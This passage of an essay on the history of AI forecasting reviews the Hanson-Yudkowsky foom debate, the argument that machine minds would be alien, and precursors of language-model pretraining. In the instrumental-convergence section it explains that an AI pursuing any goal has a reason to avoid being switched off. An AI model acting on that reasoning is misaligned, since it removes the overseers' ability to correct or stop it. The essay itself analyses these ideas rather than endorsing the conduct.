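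Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a confusing variety of forms, then converge on standards as people find out what works. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, for example. Standards also make sharing easier. He thought the variety Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences came from "visionaries", while commercial developers would have good reasons to make their systems compatible.

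1a3orn judged Hanson the clear winner. By 2023 most developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. They routinely adapted networks trained for one purpose to another, for example by extending a language model to handle images. They could even average the internal numbers of two image generators and get a working mixture. This last example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two generators shared an architecture and training data, and Yudkowsky had accepted that AIs with a common design might, with a fair amount of work, exchange what they learned.

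Training on text weakened Yudkowsky's argument in another way. He thought it would take immense work just to create a language in which two different AIs could exchange facts about the world. Language models from rival companies can exchange facts in English, because both learned it from human text.

### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned by playing against itself. At each turn it looked ahead through possible continuations to find a better move than the network had first suggested, then adjusted the network towards that move. After three days it played at a superhuman level.

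Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program had done better without any of it. Yudkowsky took Hanson's view to imply that accumulated human knowledge would prevent such rapid gains. He thought it also implied that no single laboratory would get so far ahead, because adapting AI to a new field would require components from many companies.

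Hanson thought the evidence from Go was very weak. He had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content, and a Go program is a narrow tool. He argued that one should judge how complex a broadly capable system has to be by looking at such systems, and the human brain was arguably the only example.

Go is also unusual in that a program can generate its own training data. The rules determine who has won, so every game the program plays against itself gives it a reliable result to learn from. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go was a closed system of this kind, but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in days. 1a3orn points out that a later DeepMind program for StarCraft II, a much messier video game, had to learn from human games first.

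In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, off-the-shelf design with large amounts of computing power had beaten many specialised systems. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that general systems can be simple, but it doesn't support his claim that human knowledge is dispensable, because these models got their abilities from human writing. They are also far broader than a Go program, which makes them better evidence by the standard Hanson had proposed.

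### Scoring the two forecasters

At Jane Street, Hanson argued against the motion that whoever came first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience supported the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, with many more undecided. The vote had shifted in Hanson's favor, but he remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

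Yudkowsky told the audience that the case for Cyc had been "incrementally more and more falsified" with each year. Hanson retreated a little a few days later, writing that Cyc might not yet have enough content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

Twelve years later, 1a3orn made the most systematic comparison. For each disagreement that had strong evidence by then, 1a3orn asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

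| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, but only slightly, since both were very unsure of the dates |
| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
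| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |
| Does AI need human content? | Much less than the right architecture | Yes, a great deal | Unclear, leaning to Hanson if language models matter more than AlphaGo Zero |
| Does AI need a few big insights or many small ones? | A few big ones | Many small ones | Hanson, unless "few insights" means a simple design |

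1a3orn thought that Hanson had done a little better overall, but that a reader who cared a great deal about Cyc might call it a draw. This judgment covers only these side questions, not whether foom will happen. On computing power, 1a3orn argued that good algorithms had achieved very little without large machines to run them. 1a3orn still thought algorithms mattered, and suspected that finding the right algorithms and data had become the bigger obstacle for companies with plenty of computers.

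Yudkowsky has judged the debate very differently. In a conversation quoted by 1a3orn, he said that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He said Hanson had expected systems to need separate training for many specific domains, whereas GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had expected. He recalled arguing that people can design cars although their brains have no special region for it. 1a3orn searched the book for this argument and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did argue there that a capable AI would be broad, but a broad system need not have a simple design, and 1a3orn found no clear prediction of a simple one.

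A similar dispute had begun a year earlier, when Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he had a strong record without having made forecasts that anyone could score. In the comments, Zack M. Davis suggested that a fair comparison might use, for example, Hanson's claim that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to use random human writings. Davis thought language models had pretty clearly falsified this claim. It is probably the best single point against Hanson, because he predicted an order of events and the order was wrong. It also bears most directly on learning from text. A determined defender could still reply that Cyc's own inference engine had been using Cyc all along.

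Davis did not think such examples added up to a track record. Davis warned that explaining afterwards why a view was "less surprised" by events is not much harder than arguing for the view in the first place.

Other commenters under Jotto999's post divided the credit differently. Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky looked better on the broad questions, because he had treated advanced AI as important and fairly near when many people did not. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had won the argument over general versus specialised engineering, and harshly criticised Hanson's timelines. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability and extrapolated from the answers. One researcher put progress in analogical reasoning at 5% in twenty years, which at a steady pace would leave human ability centuries away. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten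 puzzles of the kind used in that field, and it got nine right.

But Christiano did not think Yudkowsky had won the debate overall. It was mainly about whether a small group could suddenly overtake the world, and by 2022 the leading AI projects were spending billions of dollars. Oliver Habryka replied that OpenAI had made GPT-2 and GPT-3 with small teams, and that ten good people might still match the leaders. Ten months later Davis counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against the idea.

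These disagreements persist partly because both men were arguing about a distant event, not trying to forecast the next fifteen years of AI research. Reviewers now mostly score claims they made in the course of that argument. In a written conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind, and that his model of the future was not particularly meant to predict this.

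## The argument that machine minds would be alien

Yudkowsky made few predictions about the stages of AI research, but he and Bostrom both expected machine minds to differ from human minds far more than people differ from one another, above all in what they want. They based this on the idea of mind design space, the set of all possible minds, of which human minds are a small part.

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about "the space of possible minds" in 1984, when he rejected the idea of a single sharp boundary between things with minds and things without. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Shanahan (2018) includes the animals that have lived on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Sloman presented the space as something to explore, while Yudkowsky, who had already compared the likely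 psychology of AIs with that of people in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), used its size as a warning about AI.

### The premises

The full argument has to be pieced together from what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 and 2014. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The number of possible minds is astronomically large.
2. Human minds occupy a tiny region of the space, because all people have nearly the same brain design.
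3. Human motives come from an evolutionary history that an AI would not share.
4. Intelligence does not bring those motives with it, since a very capable mind could pursue almost any goal.
5. Programmers would find humanlike motives harder to build than simple, alien ones.
6. So most AIs will probably be alien, at least in their motives.

Yudkowsky drew the space of possible minds as a map, with all of humanity in a small dot. Around the dot is a region of minds that are smarter than ours but still recognisably people, then a larger region of minds that such people might grow into, and then everything else. He thought "AI" was about as informative as a word for everything that isn't a duck, so it made little sense to ask what AIs in general would do.

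Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the same point by comparing the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their brains would look almost identical side by side, and even more alike under a microscope. Their personalities seem vastly different only because people have nothing but other humans to compare them with.

Bostrom used an example from Yudkowsky to show how an AI's motives could differ from human ones. The covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed the alien would find her attractive, but attractiveness depends on the mind of the observer, and a giant insect would have no reason to share human tastes. Bostrom thought an AI could be even less humanlike than such an alien. An evolved creature would probably care about food, injury and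 its offspring, and a social one might resent cheats or worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

The fourth premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

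Bostrom gave several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then want to do it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, no discovery about morality would be enough to change what a mind does. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs. Bostrom also used a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine could be an excellent planner and lack whatever faculty it would need to grasp moral facts.

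The fifth premise is that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build than one with human values and dispositions. Bostrom's example was an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. On page 35 of *Superintelligence* he wrote that AIs "could be—indeed, it is likely that most will be—extremely alien". He expected their cognitive architectures to be very different from those of biological minds, and their early strengths and weaknesses to differ too. He thought their goals could diverge radically from ours, because human feelings such as pride would take a lot of effort to recreate. He called this both a big problem and a big opportunity.

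### What the counting argument proves

Yudkowsky supported his warning by counting the possible minds whose designs can be written in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them, a number with some 300 billion digits. A claim that all of them share some property has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has the property has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a smaller version, in which a billion yes-or-no design choices produce 2^1,000,000,000 minds.

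These figures overstate the number of independent tests. Most strings of a trillion bits would not describe a mind, and a claim can hold across an enormous set if there is a reason for it. Bostrom himself generalised over much of the space in his 2012 paper, which argued that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones (the instrumental convergence thesis). An AI that wants to count sand next year cannot do so if someone switches it off this year, so it has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't value its own survival. The counting argument weakens claims that people make by imagining themselves in the machine's place, but not claims like Bostrom's.

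Yudkowsky also wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. People and petunias share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years, whereas two AIs may have no parts in common. One reader agreed that the space of possible minds was very large but objected to this comparison. Every English document contains the word "the", the reader argued, but that doesn't make *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu more alike than an English novel and a Russian one. How different two minds are depends on which features one compares. A language model has its users' vocabulary and most of their stock examples, though it shares no proteins with them.

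### From possible minds to probable ones

One conceivable exception is enough to show that no law makes every mind humanlike. A forecast about the minds people will actually build requires a probability for each design. If *p*(*m*) is the chance that a given way of building AI ends in design *m*, then the chance of a humanlike result is

P(humanlike) = the sum of *p*(*m*) over all humanlike designs *m*.

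The probability that a machine mind would be humanlike equals the humanlike share of the space of possible minds only if every design is equally likely to be built.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million possible designs, and 100 of them would seem humanlike in conversation. Programmers who write goals by hand can produce 10,000 of the designs, including two of the humanlike ones. A training process that learns from human records can produce only 200, but 80 of those are humanlike. Each method is equally likely to produce any of the designs it can.

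| How builders arrive at a design | Designs within reach | Humanlike ones among them | Chance of a humanlike result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole space | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Goals written by hand | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Learning from human records | 200 | 80 | 40% |

Adding a billion alien designs that neither programmers nor the training process can reach lowers the chance of drawing a humanlike mind at random to about one in ten million. It doesn't change the chance that programmers or the training process will produce one. If the training process is three times as likely to end at each humanlike design it can reach as at each alien one, its chance of producing a humanlike mind rises from 40% to 67%.

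The example can also support the other side. Suppose that only ten of the 80 designs that talk like people also want what people want. If every reachable design is again equally likely, the training process produces humanlike conversation 40% of the time but humanlike motives only 5% of the time. Nobody knows the real numbers, but they depend on the building process and can't be worked out from the size of the space.

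An early critic, the AI developer Goertzel (2010), tried to reconstruct the institute's argument for expecting catastrophe in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He had once been director of research at the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, but he said he had never seen the argument laid out clearly. His version began with the premise that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible but wasn't convinced, and he was more doubtful about the steps that followed, such as the claim that human values are fragile. He complained that showing a scary outcome is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He thought developers would do best to pass on human values by interacting with an AI in real life, and to learn about machine ethics by studying early systems such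 as "artificial toddlers".

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post distinguished possible minds from those that people could invent in the near term. The commenter wondered how far the second group would overlap with evolved minds, but could think of no compelling argument either way. In a 2016 comment on Econlib, an economics website, Yudkowsky accepted the general principle, agreeing that "only probabilities matter".

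*Counting arguments and AI*, a blog post, compares the reasoning to the familiar mistake of treating evolution as a random draw from all possible proteins. Such a draw would almost never produce a particular protein, but evolution modifies parts that already exist. Hands and feet have much the same bones in different arrangements, and the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar. A process that improves in small steps from a particular starting point can reach results that a random draw would almost never produce. Developers also train neural networks through small adjustments, so we can learn little about them from the odds of a random draw. The comparison doesn't show that training leads to humanlike minds, however, since small steps can also lead to an alien one.

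Besides the counting argument, Bostrom claimed that simple goals are easier to build than human ones. This is a claim about *p*(*m*), and it is sensible if programmers have to write the goals. A programmer can define a count of sand grains in a few lines but has no idea how to define pride. The claim is much weaker for a system that learns from human writing, because the system learns to express pride without being given a definition, though it may not acquire the motive.

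### The best case for the defenders

Defenders of the argument can fairly say that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were concerned with a machine's motives and inner workings, not with how it would talk. In support, they can cite Bostrom's 2012 paper, which gives ELIZA as an example of misplaced anthropomorphism. ELIZA was a very simple conversation program from the 1960s to which people attributed real understanding. The example suggests that Bostrom didn't regard humanlike conversation as strong evidence of a humanlike mind, so a machine that converses well would give him no reason to change his position.

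They can add that Yudkowsky was warning people against assuming that an intelligent machine would be kind. He opens a draft of his 2008 book chapter (Yudkowsky 2006) by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He advised people not to invent reasons why an arbitrary powerful system would be friendly, but to choose a particular system that they had grounds to expect would have good effects. This advice counts equally against confident predictions that a system would hate people, and he observed that natural selection neither hates people nor leaves them alone.

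Bostrom also said in a footnote that his orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that builders could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. He thought people could predict a machine's motives in some cases, such as when its designers were competent enough to give it the goals they intended, or when it inherited motives from a "human template", as a faithful brain emulation would. Even then he urged caution, because copying or later enhancement might corrupt the values. A language model's connection to any human template is much less direct, so it calls for at least as much caution.

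On this reading, a well-behaved language model refutes none of the first four premises. But a warning against assumptions is not evidence that AIs will be alien. Bostrom does forecast on page 35 that AIs will likely be alien, in their cognitive architecture as well as their goals. That forecast depends on the fifth premise, about what is easy to build, and therefore on how people build AI.

Readers often took away something stronger than either version. The blogger Milan quoted the page 35 passage in a post whose title, *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*, dropped Bostrom's "could" and "likely". *Singin' the Android Blues*, an essay in the religious magazine First Things, used Yudkowsky's map to argue that it was naive to believe that an AI from this space could reliably pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The map doesn't support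 that conclusion, because engineers who want a machine to pass can aim for the part of the space where machines do.

Critics therefore have to decide which version of the argument to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument, and responded instead to a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One reader objected that critics could still look for the best version across several texts.

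### Jacob Cannell's dissent

The programmer Jacob Cannell rejected the idea that machine minds would be alien in 2010. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, he assumed that developers would find it reasonably efficient to base an AI loosely on the human brain. He proposed raising a community of such AIs in a simulated world, without telling them it was simulated. They would be friendly to humans because they would "think like and think they are humans". He expected the technology to be ready between about 2020 and 2030.

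The post bases the likeness on the brain-inspired design and the human upbringing. In the discussion below it, a defender of the proposal, probably Cannell himself, argued from culture instead. Human brains, he wrote, are just enlarged ape brains with perhaps one new trick, language. On this view, technology and most of what we call intelligence came from the culture that language made possible, and Einstein raised by wolves would have had the same brain but none of the achievements. This is close to Hanson's explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but it leads to a different conclusion about machines. If culture makes a mind human, a machine that absorbs the culture should turn out fairly human too.

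Other readers disputed the inference that humanlike AIs would be friendly. One pointed out that many humans are not friendly to other humans. Cannell replied that most are, and that designers could control such traits. Another reader compared his plan to ten-year-olds trying to trick a brilliant and manipulative adult. Both objections show that a humanlike mind could be dangerous, particularly if it had far more power than any person, but neither shows that the AIs would be alien.

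Cannell gave the idea a firmer basis in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He proposed that people learn all their important mental algorithms and are born with only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He described the layout as equivalent to "a prior over mindspace", meaning a set of starting probabilities over possible minds, which experience then narrows. The counting argument lacks such a prior. If Cannell was right, two learners with quite different hardware could end up with similar minds after similar experience.

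The philosopher Clark (2015) doubted in *You Are What You Eat* that machine minds would be alien. He was responding to people who expected machines to become alien by finding patterns within patterns in masses of data. His subtitle emphasizes where the data come from, referring to "home-grown" AIs and a "big data food chain".

By 2023 Cannell could cite working systems as evidence. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he compared language model training to distillation, in which engineers train one neural network to imitate others from their recorded inputs and outputs. On this view, people are the networks being imitated and the internet holds a partial record of their outputs, so training on it partly distils human minds. Cannell called the width of mindspace "completely irrelevant" and said that his approach had correctly predicted humanlike cognition in language models. He deserves credit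 for expecting humanlike machines when prominent forecasters did not, and for attributing the likeness to learning. But his 2010 post described AIs growing up in a simulated society and didn't propose training a network to predict existing text.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, likewise expected AI systems to occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds. He compared this to real data with many dimensions, which usually fill only a small part of the space available to them. He added that AI systems learn mostly from human-written text, through processes he considered fairly similar to human learning.

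Several of Cannell's readers were not persuaded. One argued that a model can reproduce human mistakes without thinking as people do, because modelling human thoughts is only one way to get good at predicting text. If so, training on text rules out minds that predict it badly but may still leave a wide range of minds that predict it well, and these need not all think as people do. Another suggested that an AI's circumstances would make it alien whatever its training, since anyone who could send perfect copies of themselves over the internet would think very differently about their life.

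Cannell wrote that distillation from a human source does not strongly imply that an AI will share our goals, and that AI is dangerous because "we are dangerous". He put the chance of doom at perhaps 5% to 10%, and thought that if AI did wipe out humanity, it would probably do so by slowly outcompeting people in the economy.

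## Earlier ideas that came close, 1950 to 2017

Cannell's plan to give machines a human upbringing had a precedent from sixty years earlier. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), from which Bostrom took the child machine, proposed imitation as the test of a thinking machine and teaching as the way to build one. Turing kept the two separate, but pretraining combines them, because a language model learns by imitating text and developers score it on how well it does so.

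In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. He assumed that its best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give. In one sample exchange, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that instantly gave the right sum might reveal itself.

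Turing estimated that a machine would need at most about 10^9 bits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate he reckoned that sixty people might finish the programming in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He proposed the child machine as a quicker method, hoping that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets.

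Turing saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach a machine very slowly, because their number limits how much a pupil can learn from them. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So Turing also wanted an "unemotional" channel through which a teacher could give the machine orders in a symbolic language. He thought it worth trying, too, to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them.

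All these methods need a teacher who works with the machine. Turing did mention a large body of writing, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but he used it only to show how much storage 10^9 bits was and didn't suggest that the machine learn from it. He estimated the eleventh edition at 2 × 10^9 bits, and the computer he used at Manchester could have held less than a ten-thousandth of that.

### Shannon's guessing game

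In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had people predict text, as language models do in pretraining. He wanted to measure how much information a letter of English carries, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits, but English is more predictable than that, so its letters carry less on average.

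| What the predictor knows | Bits per letter |
|---|---|
| Only that there are 27 symbols | 4.76 |
| How common each symbol is | 4.03 |
| Also the symbol before | 3.32 |
| Also the two symbols before | 3.1 |
| About 100 symbols before, with a person predicting | 0.6 to 1.3 |

The first figure depends only on the number of symbols. Shannon calculated the next three from frequency tables, but no tables existed for combinations of more than three letters. He therefore turned to people, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has "an enormous knowledge" of its statistics without being aware of it.

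In the simplest version of the experiment, Shannon chose a short passage that the subject had never seen and asked them to guess it letter by letter, giving the right letter after each wrong guess. One subject correctly guessed 89 of the 129 letters and spaces, or 69%, in a description of a lamp on a desk. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

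Next, Shannon had the subject keep guessing each letter until the guess was right. Of 102 symbols in another passage, the subject got 79 on the first guess and eight on the second, and only eight took more than five guesses. For the main measurement, Shannon used a hundred fifteen-letter samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and a similar test in which the subject could see about 100 letters before guessing. In the second test, the first guess was right 80% of the time.

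To turn guesses into bits, let *q₁* be the share of letters that the subject got on the first guess, *q₂* the share on the second, and so on. Shannon proved that the information per letter, for an ideal guesser, lies between these limits:

sum of *i* (*qᵢ* − *qᵢ₊₁*) log₂ *i*  ≤  bits per letter  ≤  − sum of *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*

Suppose a subject gets 80% of letters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. The formulas give a lower limit of 0.4 bits and an upper limit of 0.72. The higher figure is correct if the subject was 80% sure of every letter, and the lower one is correct if the subject was certain of 60% of the letters and thought two choices equally likely for each of the rest. We can't tell which from the order of the guesses, so Shannon's range for English is wide.

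Shannon also noticed that a list of the wrong guesses is enough to recover the whole passage. An identical twin who thought exactly like the subject could make the same guesses and use the list to correct each mistake. Shannon sketched a communication system on this principle, with the same prediction device at both ends of the line.

Shannon had the right task and a way to score it. But his subjects already knew English, and he was trying to measure the language. He didn't propose that a machine could learn English by playing the guessing game many times.

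### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same problem

Shannon's imaginary twins show why anyone who can predict a text can also compress it. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability *p*. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The following table applies this formula to a four-word sentence, with invented probabilities.

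| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 |
| barked | 1/16 | 4 |
| loudly | 1/4 | 2 |
| Whole sentence | 1/32,768 | 15 |

Because the probabilities of the words multiply, the bits needed to encode them add. A predictor that ignored the context and treated 65,536 words as equally likely would need 16 bits for each word, or 64 bits for all four. A predictor with better statistics about what dogs do might give "barked" a probability of 1/4, which would cut the original total of 15 bits to 13.

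Arithmetic coding comes very close to these code lengths in practice. It represents each text as a stretch of a line from 0 to 1. The predictor assigns an eighth of the line to texts that begin with "The", a sixty-fourth of that stretch to those that continue with "dog", and so on. The whole sentence gets 1/32,768 of the line, and it takes about 15 binary digits to pick out a point inside that stretch. The receiver runs the same predictor, divides the line in the same way, and reads the sentence back from the point.

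The computer scientist Matt Mahoney explained in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) why people cannot act as Shannon's twins. No two people would agree on the exact probabilities, and one person's estimates change from moment to moment. Computers can act as the twins because they can repeat a calculation exactly.

During pretraining, developers adjust a language model to lower its average value of −log₂ *p* on real text, up to a constant factor. This is the quantity in the table, so they are also training a compressor. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), the physicists Scheibner, Smith and Bialek describe Shannon's game as essentially the training objective of language models, and they play it with four models. Given 100 characters of web text, the models had averages within Shannon's range, and these kept falling slowly as the context grew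 to about 10,000 characters. Shannon had suspected that paragraphs and chapters would make English more predictable still, but he had no practical way to test it. Poetry was harder for the models to predict than ordinary web text, and Shannon had reported that people found it harder than ordinary literary prose.

### Compression as a test of intelligence

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a good enough predictor of text would be intelligent by Turing's standard. He pointed out that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as completing "Roses are". He considered perfect compression harder than the imitation game, because a compressor needs the right probability for every possible continuation, while a player needs only plausible answers.

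Mahoney tried seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, after reducing both books to Shannon's 27 symbols. The best program needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice* and 1.94 for Hardy, while people need at most 1.3 for English narrative. He then scrambled Hardy's text by swapping phrases, whole words, or letters within words. The scrambling generally reduced compression more for the better programs, which suggests that those programs already used grammar and meaning to some extent.

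The 2006 paper explains how a predictor could hold a conversation. If a machine can compute the probability of any string of text, it can compute the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q*:

P(*a* | *q*) = P(*q* followed by *a*) / P(*q*)

Suppose the question "What colour is the sky?" has a probability of ten in a trillion, and the same question followed by "Blue" has a probability of six in a trillion (both numbers are invented). The machine should then answer "Blue" 60% of the time. Given the right probabilities, it would answer as people do, and a judge could not tell it from a person.

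This comes very close to describing a language model. But the argument works only if the probabilities describe how a person would answer a judge. A model trained on encyclopedia articles learns how articles continue, and few articles contain conversations. Mahoney recognised part of this problem, writing that a model for a particular purpose would need knowledge collected for that purpose. Developers now address the problem largely in post-training.

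He also called it an open question whether a machine could learn language from raw text, because people learn some of what they can put into words by other means, such as looking at the sky. But he thought a machine could learn from words anything that a judge could test in words, since a blind person can say that the sky is blue after hearing it from someone else. He preferred learning to hand-coding, which he thought had failed for fifty years, and he gave Cyc as an example of that failure.

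### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, the AI researcher who devised AIXI, funded a contest on this principle in 2006. Entrants had to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia into as small a file as possible. In 2020 Hutter raised the amount of text to a gigabyte and the nominal prize fund from €50,000 to €500,000. Someone who beats the record by 3% wins 3% of the fund.

The Hutter Prize's organisers chose Wikipedia as a snapshot of human knowledge and hoped that better compressors would lead to general AI. The FAQ in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* illustrates the connection with a passage, about web documents, that is missing some words. To fill the gap before "types" with "two", a reader has to understand that the sentence is counting the two types that follow. Other gaps require grammar or knowledge of markup languages. The more of the text a program understands, the more it can leave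 out and restore later.

The organisers also defend using only text. They think a machine could plausibly learn from text anything it could demonstrate through text, and cite the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as evidence. Turing had cited Keller too, but only to show that a pupil can learn without sight or hearing as long as teacher and pupil can communicate. Her example supports his point better than theirs, because she could touch the things that words named.

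Progress has been steady but slow. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* shows the record for the smaller file falling from an initial 18.3 million bytes in March 2006 to a final 15.3 million in 2017. The record for the gigabyte file fell from 116.7 million bytes in 2019 to 110.8 million in September 2024, which earned the eighth award. The eight awards total less than €40,000.

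The 2024 record works out to about 0.89 bits per character, within the range Shannon found for people. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because about a quarter of the file is links, tables and other markup. Predicting one file well is also easier than what Mahoney's argument requires, which is assigning the right probability to any string, including questions nobody has asked before.

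*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the contest had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI because entrants must count the size of the decompression program along with the compressed file. Without this rule, someone could put the whole text in the program and submit an empty file. But the rule also counts everything a large model has learned before it sees the file. By the essay's calculation, a model that is one terabyte larger than another, and saves 0.01 bits more per byte of text, would have to compress about 800 terabytes to make up for its size.

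An entrant can get round the rule by submitting an untrained network, which takes up little space and learns from the file as it goes. The organisers report that large neural networks have achieved the best compression this way but are too slow for the contest, which allows only a single processor core and no graphics chips. In 2021 the programmer Fabrice Bellard used a graphics chip to run a transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a related contest that Mahoney runs. The transformer beat the leading conventional program on the gigabyte file.

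### How much text is enough?

Mahoney had limited his benchmark to a gigabyte of text. He estimated that a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening gets through about that much language in a lifetime. The size also matched Turing's figure of 10^9 bits, counting one bit for each of a billion characters. He worried that more text would produce worse models, because with a collection as large as Google's, a program could count how often a sentence occurred instead of using grammar and meaning, as people can, to judge sentences they have never seen.

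In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, took almost the opposite view in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They noted that even an incomplete grammar of English ran to more than 1,700 pages, and questioned whether the study of language would ever have the elegance of physics. They argued that simple models with a lot of data "trump" more elaborate models with less. Their simple models included n-grams, which predict a word from counts of the short sequences in which it has appeared. Pereira (2009) wrote when announcing the article that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were to write "extremely elegant theories".

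In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira discussed a collection of a trillion words from unfiltered web pages, with spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences left in. They wrote that it could serve as the basis of a complete model for certain tasks, "if only we ...".

Mahoney wanted a general predictor that could handle new sentences but limited the text, while Halevy and colleagues wanted as much text as possible but recommended methods that relied heavily on counting. An n-gram model that has seen "the dog barked" many times learns nothing from it about wolves. Later language models combined a large body of text with a network that can apply patterns to sentences it has never seen. Mahoney's worry was reasonable in 2006, since the programs he knew might well have used extra text mainly for counting.

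### Copying one person from the outside

Other writers approached imitation through the wish to survive death. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, a book about the future of robots and human minds. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) called learning a faster kind of evolution that stores its results in changeable connections between cells. He also discussed ways of moving a mind from the brain into a machine, and offered a more "psychological" method for readers who found the others too invasive.

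In this version, a person carries a small computer through the prime of life, perhaps in the form of glasses. Its makers have programmed it with "the universals of human mentality", the wearer's genetic makeup and whatever details of the wearer's life are available. The computer listens to the wearer and becomes an excellent mimic. It learns the person from their behaviour, so nobody has to scan the brain.

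This is imitation of recorded human behaviour, thirty years before language models made it practical. But the plan assumes that someone has already programmed in what all people have in common, which is most of what a mimic needs to know. Before a machine can learn how a particular woman tells a joke, it needs to know what a joke is. A language model gets this shared knowledge from pretraining on the writing of millions of people. A developer can use a small amount of text to teach the model one person's manner only after that.

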